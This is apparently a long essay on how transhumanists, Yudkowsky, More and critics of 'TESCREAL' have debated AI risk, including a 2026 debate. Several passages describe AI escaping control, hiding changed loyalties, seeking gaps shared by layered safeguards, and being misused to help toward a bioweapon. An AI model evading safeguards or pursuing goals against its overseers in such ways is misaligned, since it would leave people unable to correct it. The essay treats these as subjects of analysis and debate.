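Wood objected mainly that More offered only two choices: stopping advanced AI out of fear or hurrying towards its benefits. Wood compares the future to a fertile valley beyond a river and a swamp full of predators. Travellers can study the ground, look for an easier crossing or build a bridge instead of turning back or wading straight in.

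Wood is sympathetic to the transhumanist project. He is part-time executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and has promoted its experiments on extending the healthy lives of middle-aged mice. He insists that people who worry about AI catastrophe are not giving up the opportunity, because they want to improve the chances of a wonderful outcome. In *An audacious singularity analogy*, Wood (2025) later called highlighting the dangers of AI "necessary but not sufficient", which leaves room for More's emphasis on hope.

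He proposes that regulators let people make mistakes and learn from them when failures would be local, but require much more care beforehand when a failure could be global and final. This keeps most of the proactionary principle and changes only its weakest part.

More denied that he had offered only two choices. He pointed out that his essay listed measures that would slow AI development compared with doing nothing, and said that none of Wood's closing suggestions conflicted with his own. He favored insurance, product recalls, and having courts hold the creators and users of AI responsible under existing liability law. He opposed a central department of AI, citing American nuclear regulation as a warning and the economist Gordon Tullock's work on how agencies behave. He argued that regulators respond to their own incentives and are often influenced by the industries they oversee.

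So the remaining disagreement is largely about institutions. More has good reason to ask whether a real agency would keep to Wood's distinction or gradually start treating every harm as ruin. But liability is a poor substitute in the cases that worry Wood most, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and no court would exist after extinction to award damages. Compulsory insurance might still discourage recklessness if insurers could estimate the risk, but More himself calls AI inherently uncertain.

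### More and effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technological progress, especially in AI, to go faster. The encyclopedia article *Effective accelerationism* traces the earliest known mention of the movement to a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous authors, and describes the movement as heavily rooted in transhumanism and extropianism. One of the four, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, who also founded the company Extropic. Some older extropians were pleased, and the website Turing Church published a post titled *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023).

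More shares the accelerationists' presumption in favour of innovation and much of their distrust of regulators. His worry about agencies resembles an argument from a16z, the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen, a prominent e/acc supporter. The firm compares campaigners for AI regulation to the Baptists who supported Prohibition, whose sincere concern gave cover to bootleggers who profited from the ban. More and the firm both trace fear of AI to a much older human taste for stories of doom.

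But More would accept a good deal of caution that a consistent accelerationist would resist. He opposes connecting powerful AI to potentially dangerous systems, prefers special-purpose AI to general AI, and wants reasonable transparency from the industry. He also opposes exempting AI companies from liability.

Extropians and accelerationists also differ about the purpose of progress. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* calls the accelerationists' vision of the future "more or less identical" to that of the effective altruists they mock for excessive caution. More's vision is not quite the same as either. In the accelerationists' more cosmic writing, life fulfils the universe's purpose by spreading and using up ever more energy, whereas extropians wanted longer and freer lives for individual people. Someone who took the cosmic purpose literally could be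 content for machines to replace humanity, provided the machines used more energy. But More wants AI largely because it might keep the people now alive from dying.

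## Yudkowsky's turn from hastening superintelligence to stopping it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now More's best-known opponent on AI, once wanted it sooner than More did. As a teenager on the Extropians list, he wanted people to build superintelligence as quickly as they could, and at twenty he helped found an institute to do it. Between 2000 and 2003 he concluded that a superintelligence would be good only if its builders knew how to make it good, but he still meant to build one. Much later, as other people's AI systems improved and his own institute's research stalled, he concluded that everyone should stop trying to build one.

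### The hurry of the 1990s

In a 1998 post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalled borrowing Vernor Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading that history would reach a point beyond which people could no longer understand the world. He decided at once that Vinge was right and that he had found his life's work. Within months, aged seventeen, he wrote "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay to the Extropians in *Sites*, describing it as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. The essay offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

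Yudkowsky had grown up among people who saw critics of technology as the heirs of those who opposed vaccination and steam engines. In *Raised in Technophilia*, a 2008 autobiographical essay on the website Read the Sequences, he dates his first doubt to an argument about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998. Other technophiles expected defence to be easy and talked of unassailable diamond walls. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and first realised that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. But he concluded only that AI had to come before nanotechnology, and that he should keep hurrying to develop it, as he had already planned. Bostrom recommended the same order in 2002.

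Yudkowsky didn't think AI needed the same caution, because he believed intelligence led to goodness. He reasoned that understanding morality must take intelligence, since you cannot explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. As he recalls on Read the Sequences, he inferred that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality".

By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument he considered formal, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and *V* the value that building a superintelligence would add if it does. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so building one adds no value. The expected gain is therefore *pV* + (1 − *p*) × 0, or *pV*, which is positive if *V* is positive, however small *p* may be. Yudkowsky took *V* to be positive because a superintelligence would work out the right thing to do better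 than people could, and then do it. By this reasoning, it would kill everybody only if that were right or if nothing were right, so the possibility was no objection to building it.

The algebra is correct, but the assumptions are wrong. People would prefer to live even if the universe contained no objective values, so the second term need not be zero. A mind might also work out what is right without caring about it.

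Bostrom raised that second objection at the time. In an exchange on the mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998) quotes him as saying that a superintelligence might recognise good and bad and still lack any motive to act on the difference, as some very intelligent and wicked people do. This argument is recognisably the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom published under that name 14 years later. He wanted programmers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival, and to take as many precautions as time allowed.

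Yudkowsky called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted an AI that looked for correct answers, not one with a particular set of values, and thought it would be immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans. He also held that delay always made things worse, and that only how much worse depended on circumstances.

His reply nevertheless contained a good argument. If programmers told an AI to value human survival but defined "human" too rigidly, he wrote, it might keep people alive for an unimaginably long time while forbidding them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom. In 1998 he took the difficulty of stating human values without such a mistake as a reason not to give the machine human values at all. That difficulty later became central to his work and Bostrom's.

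### Friendly AI

In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky proposed an institution for reaching the Singularity. He and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded one, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Some histories give a later date, perhaps because the institute didn't take donations until April 2001. The organisation, now called MIRI, says its founders' goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

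The institute's tax filings from those years, however, give its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky says he added Friendliness to his plans that year after it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, was probably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want him to regret his help. So he began to work out a fallback morality, in case a superintelligence failed to find one for itself. He expected this to be a minor task, but it made him think for the first time about how to write a morality into a program.

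Yudkowsky used "Friendly", capitalised, to describe an AI whose design made it benevolent. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the features such a design would need and analysed how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. At that stage he still saw Friendly AI as a precaution and did not believe that the original plan would kill anyone.

Until 2002, Yudkowsky thought of intelligence and natural selection as opposites. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he explains that his view changed while he was writing a science-fiction story. The plot involved an imaginary physical effect that made a certain outcome happen by constraining the events that led to it. With this third example, which involved neither thought nor evolution, he saw that all three restrict the future to a small range of possible outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

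An optimisation process needs a way to predict the outcomes of possible actions and a ranking of those outcomes. The predictions do not determine the ranking, so a machine could be extremely good at steering the future towards a result that nobody wants. Yudkowsky then re-examined the goal system he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, as far as it was coherent at all, it would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

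"I knew I had to stop," Yudkowsky writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He meant that he should stop preparing to write the code. Stopping was embarrassing because his field respected people for having a project under way. He did not yet ask others to stop. He says he had treated the future as indestructible, as some teenagers treat themselves, and had never really believed that a well-meaning project could end in extinction.

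Yudkowsky wrote these essays about six years later. In them he admitted that he could not bear to reread his old work and was unsure of the order of events. The 1998 exchange supports his account on the main point, since it shows that he then held the belief he later said he had abandoned.

Readers of his 2008 essay soon questioned how much the new idea proved. One, Roko, objected that not every mind is an optimisation process with a fixed ranking of outcomes, and that assuming an AI had to be one would be dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not such optimisers but thought the insight still held. The idea refutes the belief that intelligence guarantees goodness, but it shows only that a superintelligence *could* have terrible goals. Estimating how likely that is also requires knowing something about how people will build it.

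Yudkowsky next had to decide what a Friendly AI should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that it should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and should act where those wishes agreed. He still hoped that the machine would find answers its programmers could not write down, but the answers now depended on human beings. The proposal resembles the theory of value that Bostrom had borrowed from David Lewis a year earlier. However, people's idealised wishes might not agree on much, and an AI would already have to be trustworthy before anyone could leave it to work them out.

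### Work with the Oxford institute

Much of Yudkowsky's influence came through people connected with the Future of Humanity Institute, though he never joined its staff. In November 2006 Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which the institute sponsored. Yudkowsky became one of the blog's main writers and first published the account of his reversal there. In February 2009 he used his posts from the blog to start LessWrong, a community site on rationality where the Singularity Institute found many of its recruits.

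In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog about how suddenly AI might arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky thought a single project whose AI could improve its own design might quickly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson expected improvements to come from many sources and spread through the economy, so that no project would get very far ahead. A similar doubt underlies More's confidence in trial and error.

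Yudkowsky spoke at the 2008 conference in Oxford and wrote two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. One was about the biases that distort people's judgement of such risks, and the other was about AI, which he thought might either cause a catastrophe or help prevent one. He also wrote a paper with Bostrom, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, on how to keep AI safe as it approaches human intelligence and whether machines could have moral status.

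Yudkowsky's work on a runaway intelligence explosion influenced Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to the page *Eliezer Yudkowsky* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The book also discusses coherent extrapolated volition. Bostrom also influenced Yudkowsky. He had argued for separating intelligence from goodness when Yudkowsky still rejected the idea, and Yudkowsky then worked for years on its implications.

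By 2013 the two institutes had something like a division of labour. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, someone from MIRI said it was concentrating on technical research partly because other groups, including the Oxford institute, had taken over strategy and community-building.

### From building it safely to not building it

For more than a decade after his first reversal, Yudkowsky's institute still hoped to see a superintelligence built, and perhaps to build it. In 2007 it changed its official purpose to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence. In 2010 it added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe the institute's aim entirely as reducing the risk from an intelligence explosion.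 But the mission it adopted in 2013, when it changed its name, still included creating a smarter-than-human intelligence itself "as necessary".

Other people then started building AI faster than MIRI could learn to make it safe. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Ezra Klein that he realised "humanity probably wasn't going to survive this" on the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Big Think reports. MIRI says its leaders began to worry in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon, and that by 2020 they doubted that their research or anybody else's would succeed in time. After ChatGPT brought the subject to a wide audience, MIRI moved much of its effort from mathematics to public persuasion.

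Yudkowsky's second reversal therefore rested more on a forecast than on a new idea. He had believed since 2002 that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. He later gave up hope that anyone would learn how to give a superintelligence the right goals before someone else built one.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had become MIRI's executive director in 2015, made the case for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They apply the title's claim to any superintelligence built with methods like today's. Developers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the AI is aiming at. Since training rewards behaviour, a system may score well for reasons that have little to do with what its trainers wanted. This may hardly matter while the system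 is weak, but a superintelligence could take the resources people need to live and use them for its own purposes, even if it did not hate people.

Yudkowsky and Soares want work on superintelligence to stop everywhere, because they believe a single project could kill people in every country. They propose an international treaty that the great powers would be prepared to enforce. In 2023 Yudkowsky had already called for a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, which governments would lower as training methods became more efficient.

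### Why stopping can be a transhumanist position

Yudkowsky and Soares have not given up on superintelligence, although they write in the book that humanity "could still decide not to build it". MIRI calls for a complete stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved", alignment being the task of giving AI systems goals that people would endorse. Even a hostile critic, in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, accepts that the two do not want humanity to renounce superintelligence for ever, and attacks them for the future they hope it will bring.

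Yudkowsky remained interested in a transhuman future after he stopped trying to hasten it. In 2002, he asked in *Singularity Fun Theory* whether eternal life would be boring, in the same month that his institute was still planning a self-improving AI. He later returned to the question at length on LessWrong. In March 2023, a Twitter user asked him how many people could die to prevent a disaster from AI. According to the Taipei Times (2023), he answered that there had to be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", because there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the message. The answer is alarming, but it shows that he had not lost interest in a transhuman future.

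If the danger is as great as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, anyone who accepts Bostrom's case for putting security before speed should want a temporary ban. But the ban might not be temporary, because Yudkowsky and Soares give no end date and researchers might never agree that they had solved alignment. A permanent ban would itself be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition.

Yudkowsky's proposed solution is to make people smarter. In a January 2026 debate, he said he had "some hope" for this, according to Stellar Moments' notes on the recording, *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). He argued that many humans start out friendly and that one can check whether they are still friendly after becoming smarter, whereas a weak AI that says the right things today may not be on our side once it is vastly smarter than us. He was also open to mind uploading. He suggested that a hundred "extremely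 paranoid" uploads could alter one of themselves, watch what happened, and proceed in careful steps until they could solve alignment.

Yudkowsky therefore returns to human enhancement, which the Oxford institute had set aside as too slow to matter much. If AI development stopped, enhancement would have time to work. But it carries a milder version of the same risk, because a person may also hide a change of loyalties. Bostrom had warned in 2002 that a single upload might gain enough of a lead to take over. Yudkowsky's hundred paranoid uploads are meant to watch one another for this.

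### The debate of January 2026

The transhumanist organisation Humanity+ hosted the debate online on 9 January 2026. The other speakers were More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, and there was no moderator. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had invited people to hear "four longtime friends with different views" and promised better questions instead of agreement. Giulio Prisco, who reviewed the recording for Mindplex, compared it to a revival festival for the old Extropians list, where all four speakers had once been active. He places himself "firmly and unapologetically in the hardline pro-AI camp", so his account is more useful as evidence of what that camp believes than of who won.

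More asked Yudkowsky whether he objected only to the current kind of AI or to any superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that every "black box", a system whose workings its makers cannot inspect, would lead to much the same disaster. Developers would need "extremely different technology", transparent from the start, to have any chance of a good result. He did not think better tools for reading today's systems would be enough. He compared using them to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and still getting smarter. By now he doubted that the people running AI companies would handle even a transparent system well.

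Prisco answers that any sufficiently complex system is partly a black box, and that people are black boxes to one another. This is true, but a superintelligence would lack two safeguards that people have with one another: a shared biology and long history, and the fact that no individual is strong enough to overpower everybody else.

Yudkowsky's scenarios struck More as compelling stories but not as proof. More said AIs with different origins and training would be under different pressures, and he saw no reason for them all to turn against people. Some might settle for a good enough result instead of pursuing a goal to its limit. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, will treat you just as an AI with one objective would. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many different things but still won't give you a billion dollars.

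That answer explains why variety alone is no protection, but it assumes that none of the thousand objectives is friendly, which More disputes. Vita-More similarly complains on the website of her Human+ AI Project that images like the black box and the paperclip maximiser (an AI that turns everything into paperclips) "collapse possibility into inevitability". Both are right that Yudkowsky has not shown that disaster is certain, but the case for his treaty doesn't depend on the certainty expressed in the book's title. A one-in-ten chance that everyone dies would be a strong reason to stop.

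More also repeated his doubts about large language models, adding that they had done nothing truly novel. That argument has been out of date since the mathematical results of 2026.

Sandberg argued for approximate safety. He said nobody can prove a messy system perfectly safe, but human brains are messy too, and several imperfect safeguards may together be good enough. This is called the Swiss cheese model, because the holes in one slice rarely line up with the holes in the next. Suppose four safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, only one action in 10,000 gets past them all. But an AI that attempted 10,000 such actions would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and an intelligent one would look for gaps that all four safeguards share. Sandberg conceded that layered safeguards eventually fail, and thought the practical question was whether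 people could add enough of them. His approach suits dangers that people can survive and correct, but Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence needs to get through only once.

Sandberg also worried about people using AI as a weapon. He told the others that he had come close to making a bioweapon with the help of a language model, and that a biosecurity researcher who was dismissive at first went pale on hearing more. If the notes report this correctly, this danger exists even if no AI has goals of its own.

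Sandberg and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, Sandberg said, and then "totally lost control" of humans, who care about much else. AI might escape its makers' control in the same way and become something richer than they intended. Yudkowsky did not want to bet on a blind process that has also produced a great deal of horror. The comparison supports Yudkowsky in one respect, because humans may be glad to have escaped natural selection's control but would be in its position if AI escaped theirs.

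Vita-More thought it was a mistake to expect full alignment. "We're all good people. We've known each other for decades," she told the other three. "We're not aligned." She proposed bilateral alignment, in which people would give some weight to an AI's preferences instead of only restraining it. Prisco agrees, and adds that an enslaved AI would find a way to free itself. Vita-More's remark is a good reason not to demand that an AI share every human opinion. But the four friends all want humanity to survive, and none of them could kill the others' families without consequences. Trade and mutual concession work between parties who need each other, and Yudkowsky fears a machine that would not need humans.

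Vita-More asked Yudkowsky how he would deal with people who broke an agreement not to build AI. He said that if the United States and China had agreed and North Korea defected, the two powers would bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons, because they would be "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons". Prisco reports that Yudkowsky would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war. More repeated his point that AI might save people from ageing, and argued that only a global authoritarian regime, which he regarded as an existential threat to human freedom, could really prevent its development. Sandberg thought that treaties have more force than people suppose, but that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because it keeps getting smaller and more efficient, while enriching uranium takes huge facilities.

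Yudkowsky said during the debate that the speakers had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". Most of their disagreements were indeed about what would happen, including whether opaque training tends to produce hostile goals, whether several AIs would restrain one another, whether layers of safeguards would hold against a superintelligence, and whether a ban could work without a worldwide dictatorship. On medicine, Yudkowsky shares the extropians' view of caution. In 2008 he cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States caused at least 20,000 casualties a year while preventing 5,000, and he has never thought that his case against AI applies to ordinary technology.

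The four would still disagree on some points even if they accepted the same probabilities. More puts great weight on the people now dying of ageing and on freedom from central control, and might refuse a treaty that Yudkowsky would accept almost whatever sacrifices it required. Vita-More thinks that an AI's ability to express preferences may be enough to give it a moral claim on us, which would make some ways of controlling it wrong even if they worked. Prisco, who goes furthest, believes that the future belongs to superintelligent machines and wants people to think of them as "our mind children" and as part of humanity. If machines replaced human beings, someone who accepts that view could think humanity had survived, while Yudkowsky would consider it extinct.

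## The charge that risk research is transhumanism under another name

All four speakers in the January 2026 debate would welcome a good posthuman future, and they argued mainly about how to survive long enough to reach one. Bostrom had the same hope when he began to study existential risk. Some critics outside the movement think that this shared hope matters more than the disagreements, and that research on risk is a respectable way of promoting transhumanism.

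The charge combines three claims that critics often conflate. The first is that transhumanists stressed danger because doing so protected them from criticism. The second is that transhumanism, longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority) and several related views form a single ideology descended from eugenics. The third is that speculation about future disasters diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming.

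These claims are independent. A researcher who sincerely fears extinction may still draw money away from present harms, and the danger may be real even if a researcher took up the subject cynically.

### Gleiberman's Trojan horse

Gleiberman (2023), a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, has made the most detailed case for the claim about strategy. In *Effective Altruism*, she calls the effective altruism movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that the extropians' hostility to government and boundless optimism had become a liability by the late 1990s, so Bostrom, Hughes, Pearce and others set up new organisations and presented transhumanism as a humanitarian project, which she calls "transhumanitarianism".

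At first, transhumanists promised to save lives. In 2002 Yudkowsky's institute asked donors whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. Four years later the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would save more lives than any other work, since more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that almost never kill the young. But anyone who made such promises was still openly promoting the technology, and critics could still call them naive.

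Gleiberman thinks warning about extinction worked better because of what she calls inoculation, in which people make their project harder to attack by admitting its faults in advance. A car dealer who points out a scratch may seem more trustworthy about the engine. She adds that people who discuss how to make superintelligence safe have usually stopped asking whether anyone should build it. When transhumanists describe in detail how AI could go wrong, they also spread their own idea of a good outcome.

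Effective altruism then carried these ideas to a much wider public. Newcomers hear mostly about malaria nets and deworming pills, which help very poor people cheaply. Those who become more involved hear that if a child's life matters equally however far away the child lives, it should also matter equally however far in the future the child is born. Future people could vastly outnumber everyone now alive, so the best way to help the most people may be to prevent extinction. Gleiberman believes the movement's leaders used the uncontroversial cause of helping the poor to lead people to the cause they cared about. She points out that the movement's main thinkers all had some connection with transhumanism. Toby Ord, for example, wrote the reversal test paper with Bostrom before co-founding the movement.

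Gleiberman's other evidence is a set of grants from Open Philanthropy. It gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, which later set off an industry-wide race with ChatGPT. It gave nearly $3 million to an MIT group for brain mapping, which she describes as the first step towards digital minds, and more than $8 million for anti-ageing research. It also supported AI safety work by Pieter Abbeel, who co-founded Covariant, a company whose warehouse robots replace human workers.

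These grants are better evidence of the funding's results than of the funders' motives. Gleiberman herself allows that effective altruists may have sped up harmful AI "inadvertently". The ageing grant is weak evidence of disguise, because a funder that wanted to hide an interest in longer life would be unlikely to publish a grant for research on it.

Another hostile critic, Grba (2025), gives a simpler history of effective altruism in *Insidious Imaginaries*. In Grba's account, the movement began with poverty and health, helped improve how people evaluate charities, and became longtermist as more of its members turned to the far future. If so, members changed their minds, perhaps because the argument about future children persuaded them. Ord's work with Bostrom shows that the argument was available from the beginning, but not that the malaria work was bait.

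### What rebranding would predict

The idea of inoculation is hard to test from warnings alone, because Gleiberman can count a transhumanist's praise of AI as promotion and the same person's warnings as inoculation. A better test is to ask where sincere and insincere people would behave differently.

Bostrom warned other transhumanists about existential risk first. People who adopted the subject for appearances would probably have started with outsiders and stayed cheerful among themselves. In 1999 he told other members of the Extropians list that averting threats ought to be half of transhumanism, and he criticised those who worried mainly about publicity. He also presented an early version of his 2002 paper at a Foresight Institute gathering, where he had little to gain by reassuring anyone about technology.

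Bostrom was also open about what he ultimately wanted, which people engaged in rebranding should hide. He put posthumanity into the definitions of three of his four classes of existential risk. In 2015, when *Superintelligence* had made him famous for warning about AI, he told the *Washington Post* that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that never building artificial general intelligence would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. Gleiberman quotes both men to show what they really want. The quotations do show that, but they are also evidence against concealment, since Bostrom was speaking to a national newspaper.

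A third difference is that someone who used danger as advertising would avoid any proposal that might stop the technology, whereas Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt in March 2023, the month before Gleiberman's paper appeared. Many effective altruists did regard bans as misguided at the time and treated superintelligence as inevitable, and Bostrom had long expected most bans to fail. But Yudkowsky was asking transhumanists to wait indefinitely for the technology they most wanted, which many of them hoped would save them from ageing.

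Gleiberman is right that transhumanists thought about their public image. The founders of the World Transhumanist Association wanted academic respectability, and Hughes advised the movement in 2002 that a concern with safety would win public support. By 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute had also dropped changing human beings from its stated goals. Sincere people also choose their words for an audience, so this fits either explanation. The record as a whole fits people who believed in both the danger and the promise and sometimes played down the promise in public.

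The best recent evidence of concealment concerns Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2025 Truthdig review, the philosopher Émile Torres complained mainly about what the two had left out. Their institute had written in a footnote to a 2024 report that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", and that it wanted humanity to build them once people knew how to do so safely. According to Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares kept this hope out of a book meant for a far larger audience.

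Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using "extinction" in an unusual sense. Scholars distinguish terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants. Torres argues that they object only to final extinction. In support, Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences who cared about each other and had fun. Yudkowsky added that this is not the choice people face.

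A reader who supported a ban because of the book, assuming that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted it to be permanent, could reasonably feel misled. But the omission doesn't make the warning less sound. If a superintelligence killed everyone next year, before there were any posthumans, humanity would be extinct in both senses. Torres also expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone, though not soon. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Torres thinks people could never control one, and therefore wants a permanent ban.

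### Seven ideologies in one bundle

In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres recalls having been a longtermist "true believer" who gave talks at the Future of Humanity Institute. By the end of 2019 Torres had come to think that people could use longtermism to justify extreme actions. Torres later coined the acronym TESCREAL with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, while editing a series of articles on modern eugenics. The two explain it in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

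The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence, perhaps soon. Cosmists want intelligent life to spread through space and transform itself. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing, not the older school of philosophy.

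Gebru and Torres set out their case in a 2024 paper. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence and answer that the values behind much of this effort come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Globaia notes in a summary of the paper that many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection with the TESCREAL ideologies, and that not everyone associated with these ideologies accepts all the views involved.

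The groups do overlap. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active among the extropians. Bostrom later supplied longtermists with some of their central arguments, and Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community. Someone trying to understand either man would learn a good deal from the list of seven.

James Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 with the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They share some of the criticisms of the TESCREAL philosophies and of the rich people who promote them. But they think the critics treat a varied group of thinkers as a reactionary plot by Silicon Valley elites and blame each thinker for the worst ideas of the others. They want a left-wing futurism that corrects the faults of these philosophies and offers a vision of liberation. They argued against the label again in 2025 in *Are We Living in Fast Times*,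 an episode of the podcast Bungacast that also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

Hughes has a personal interest, but he is also a good counterexample to the idea that transhumanism has a fixed politics. He is a transhumanist who wants public regulation and equal access, and the socialists Haldane and Bernal imagined a similar future long before the extropians. The complaint about conspiracy theories is less convincing. Gebru and Torres's argument does not require a secret plan, since ideas can spread openly among people who know one another and take money from the same donors.

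In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. Members of the seven groups it covers are more likely than most people to welcome a posthuman future, though an effective altruist who gives only to malaria charities may have no opinion about it. But the label does not indicate whether someone wants to speed AI up or stop it. Max More opposes even a six-month pause, while Yudkowsky would have governments bomb data centres to enforce a ban. For anyone deciding what to do about AI, that difference matters more than a shared hope about the distant future.

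Treating the groups as one can lead to mistakes. In a review of academic papers on AI and existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that close ties between Vice President JD Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped put existential risk at the centre of American policy. But Andreessen is a prominent accelerationist whose firm argues against the people who campaign for AI regulation.

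Grba proposes a smaller cluster, the "techno-utopian complex", made up of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. The three views support one another. Transhumanists expect posthumans to have very long and happy lives, total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of well-being no matter where or when it occurs, and strong longtermists conclude that people should act now to bring that future well-being about. A critic can attack any step in this reasoning without showing who belonged to which group. Grba also acknowledges that scholars of existential risk disagree among themselves.

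But Grba misreports the paper that started the field, writing that Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 as a failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. The 2002 definition mentions neither technological maturity nor space. Bostrom later used the term "technological maturity" for a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible.

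Many people who study these risks also have reasons other than transhumanism for doing so. Bareis and colleagues list the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, alongside Bostrom and Elon Musk, as signing public statements about the dangers of AI. Among the critics, Gleiberman writes that she shares the concern about emerging technologies, and Torres fears superintelligence while rejecting the whole bundle. Transhumanists did much to start the field, but a person can fear dying in a catastrophe without being a transhumanist.

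### The eugenics charge and its documents

Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human species by influencing who has children or which genes those children inherit. Twentieth-century governments pursued it through forced sterilisation and, in Nazi Germany, mass murder. Some philosophers now use the word more broadly, to include parents freely choosing among embryos. Much of the dispute about Bostrom depends on which meaning people have in mind.

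The historical connection to eugenics is clear. According to the University of Fribourg, Julian Huxley continued to promote eugenics after the Second World War and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. He had published his essay "Transhumanism" two years before taking the post. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a longtermist's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "indisputable" that people can tie work on existential risk to racist or eugenic precedents, and accepts that some of the attacks have merit.

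This history can't show what present-day researchers believe. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and statisticians can use it without endorsing his views on breeding. The extropians took more from Hayek and Ayn Rand than from Huxley. Still, people can inherit assumptions from a tradition without noticing, so it is worth checking what Bostrom wrote.

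In 1996, as a student in London, Nick Bostrom joined a discussion on the Extropians list about offensive ways of communicating. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reproduces part of his message. He gave the example of a sentence saying that black people are more stupid than white people, and wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that he had begun to doubt whether he would have much success talking like that, because most people would hear it as an expression of hatred. He then used a racial slur to spell out what he thought they would hear, but he had stated the claim about intelligence as his own view.

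The other main text is a passage in the 2002 paper headed "'Dysgenic' pressures". Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* mentions it when reporting that critics had already called longtermist thought eugenicist. In the passage, Bostrom suggests that an advanced society may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and writes that intellectual achievement and fertility seem to be negatively correlated "in some places". If this continued for long enough, he said, humans might evolve into a less intelligent but more fertile species and never become posthuman.

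Bostrom then gives three reasons for not worrying much. IQ scores rose dramatically during the twentieth century, though he says it is unsettled whether people really became more intelligent. Parents may soon be able to give their children genes associated with intelligence, health and long life. Natural human evolution is also so slow that other developments will probably make the question irrelevant first.

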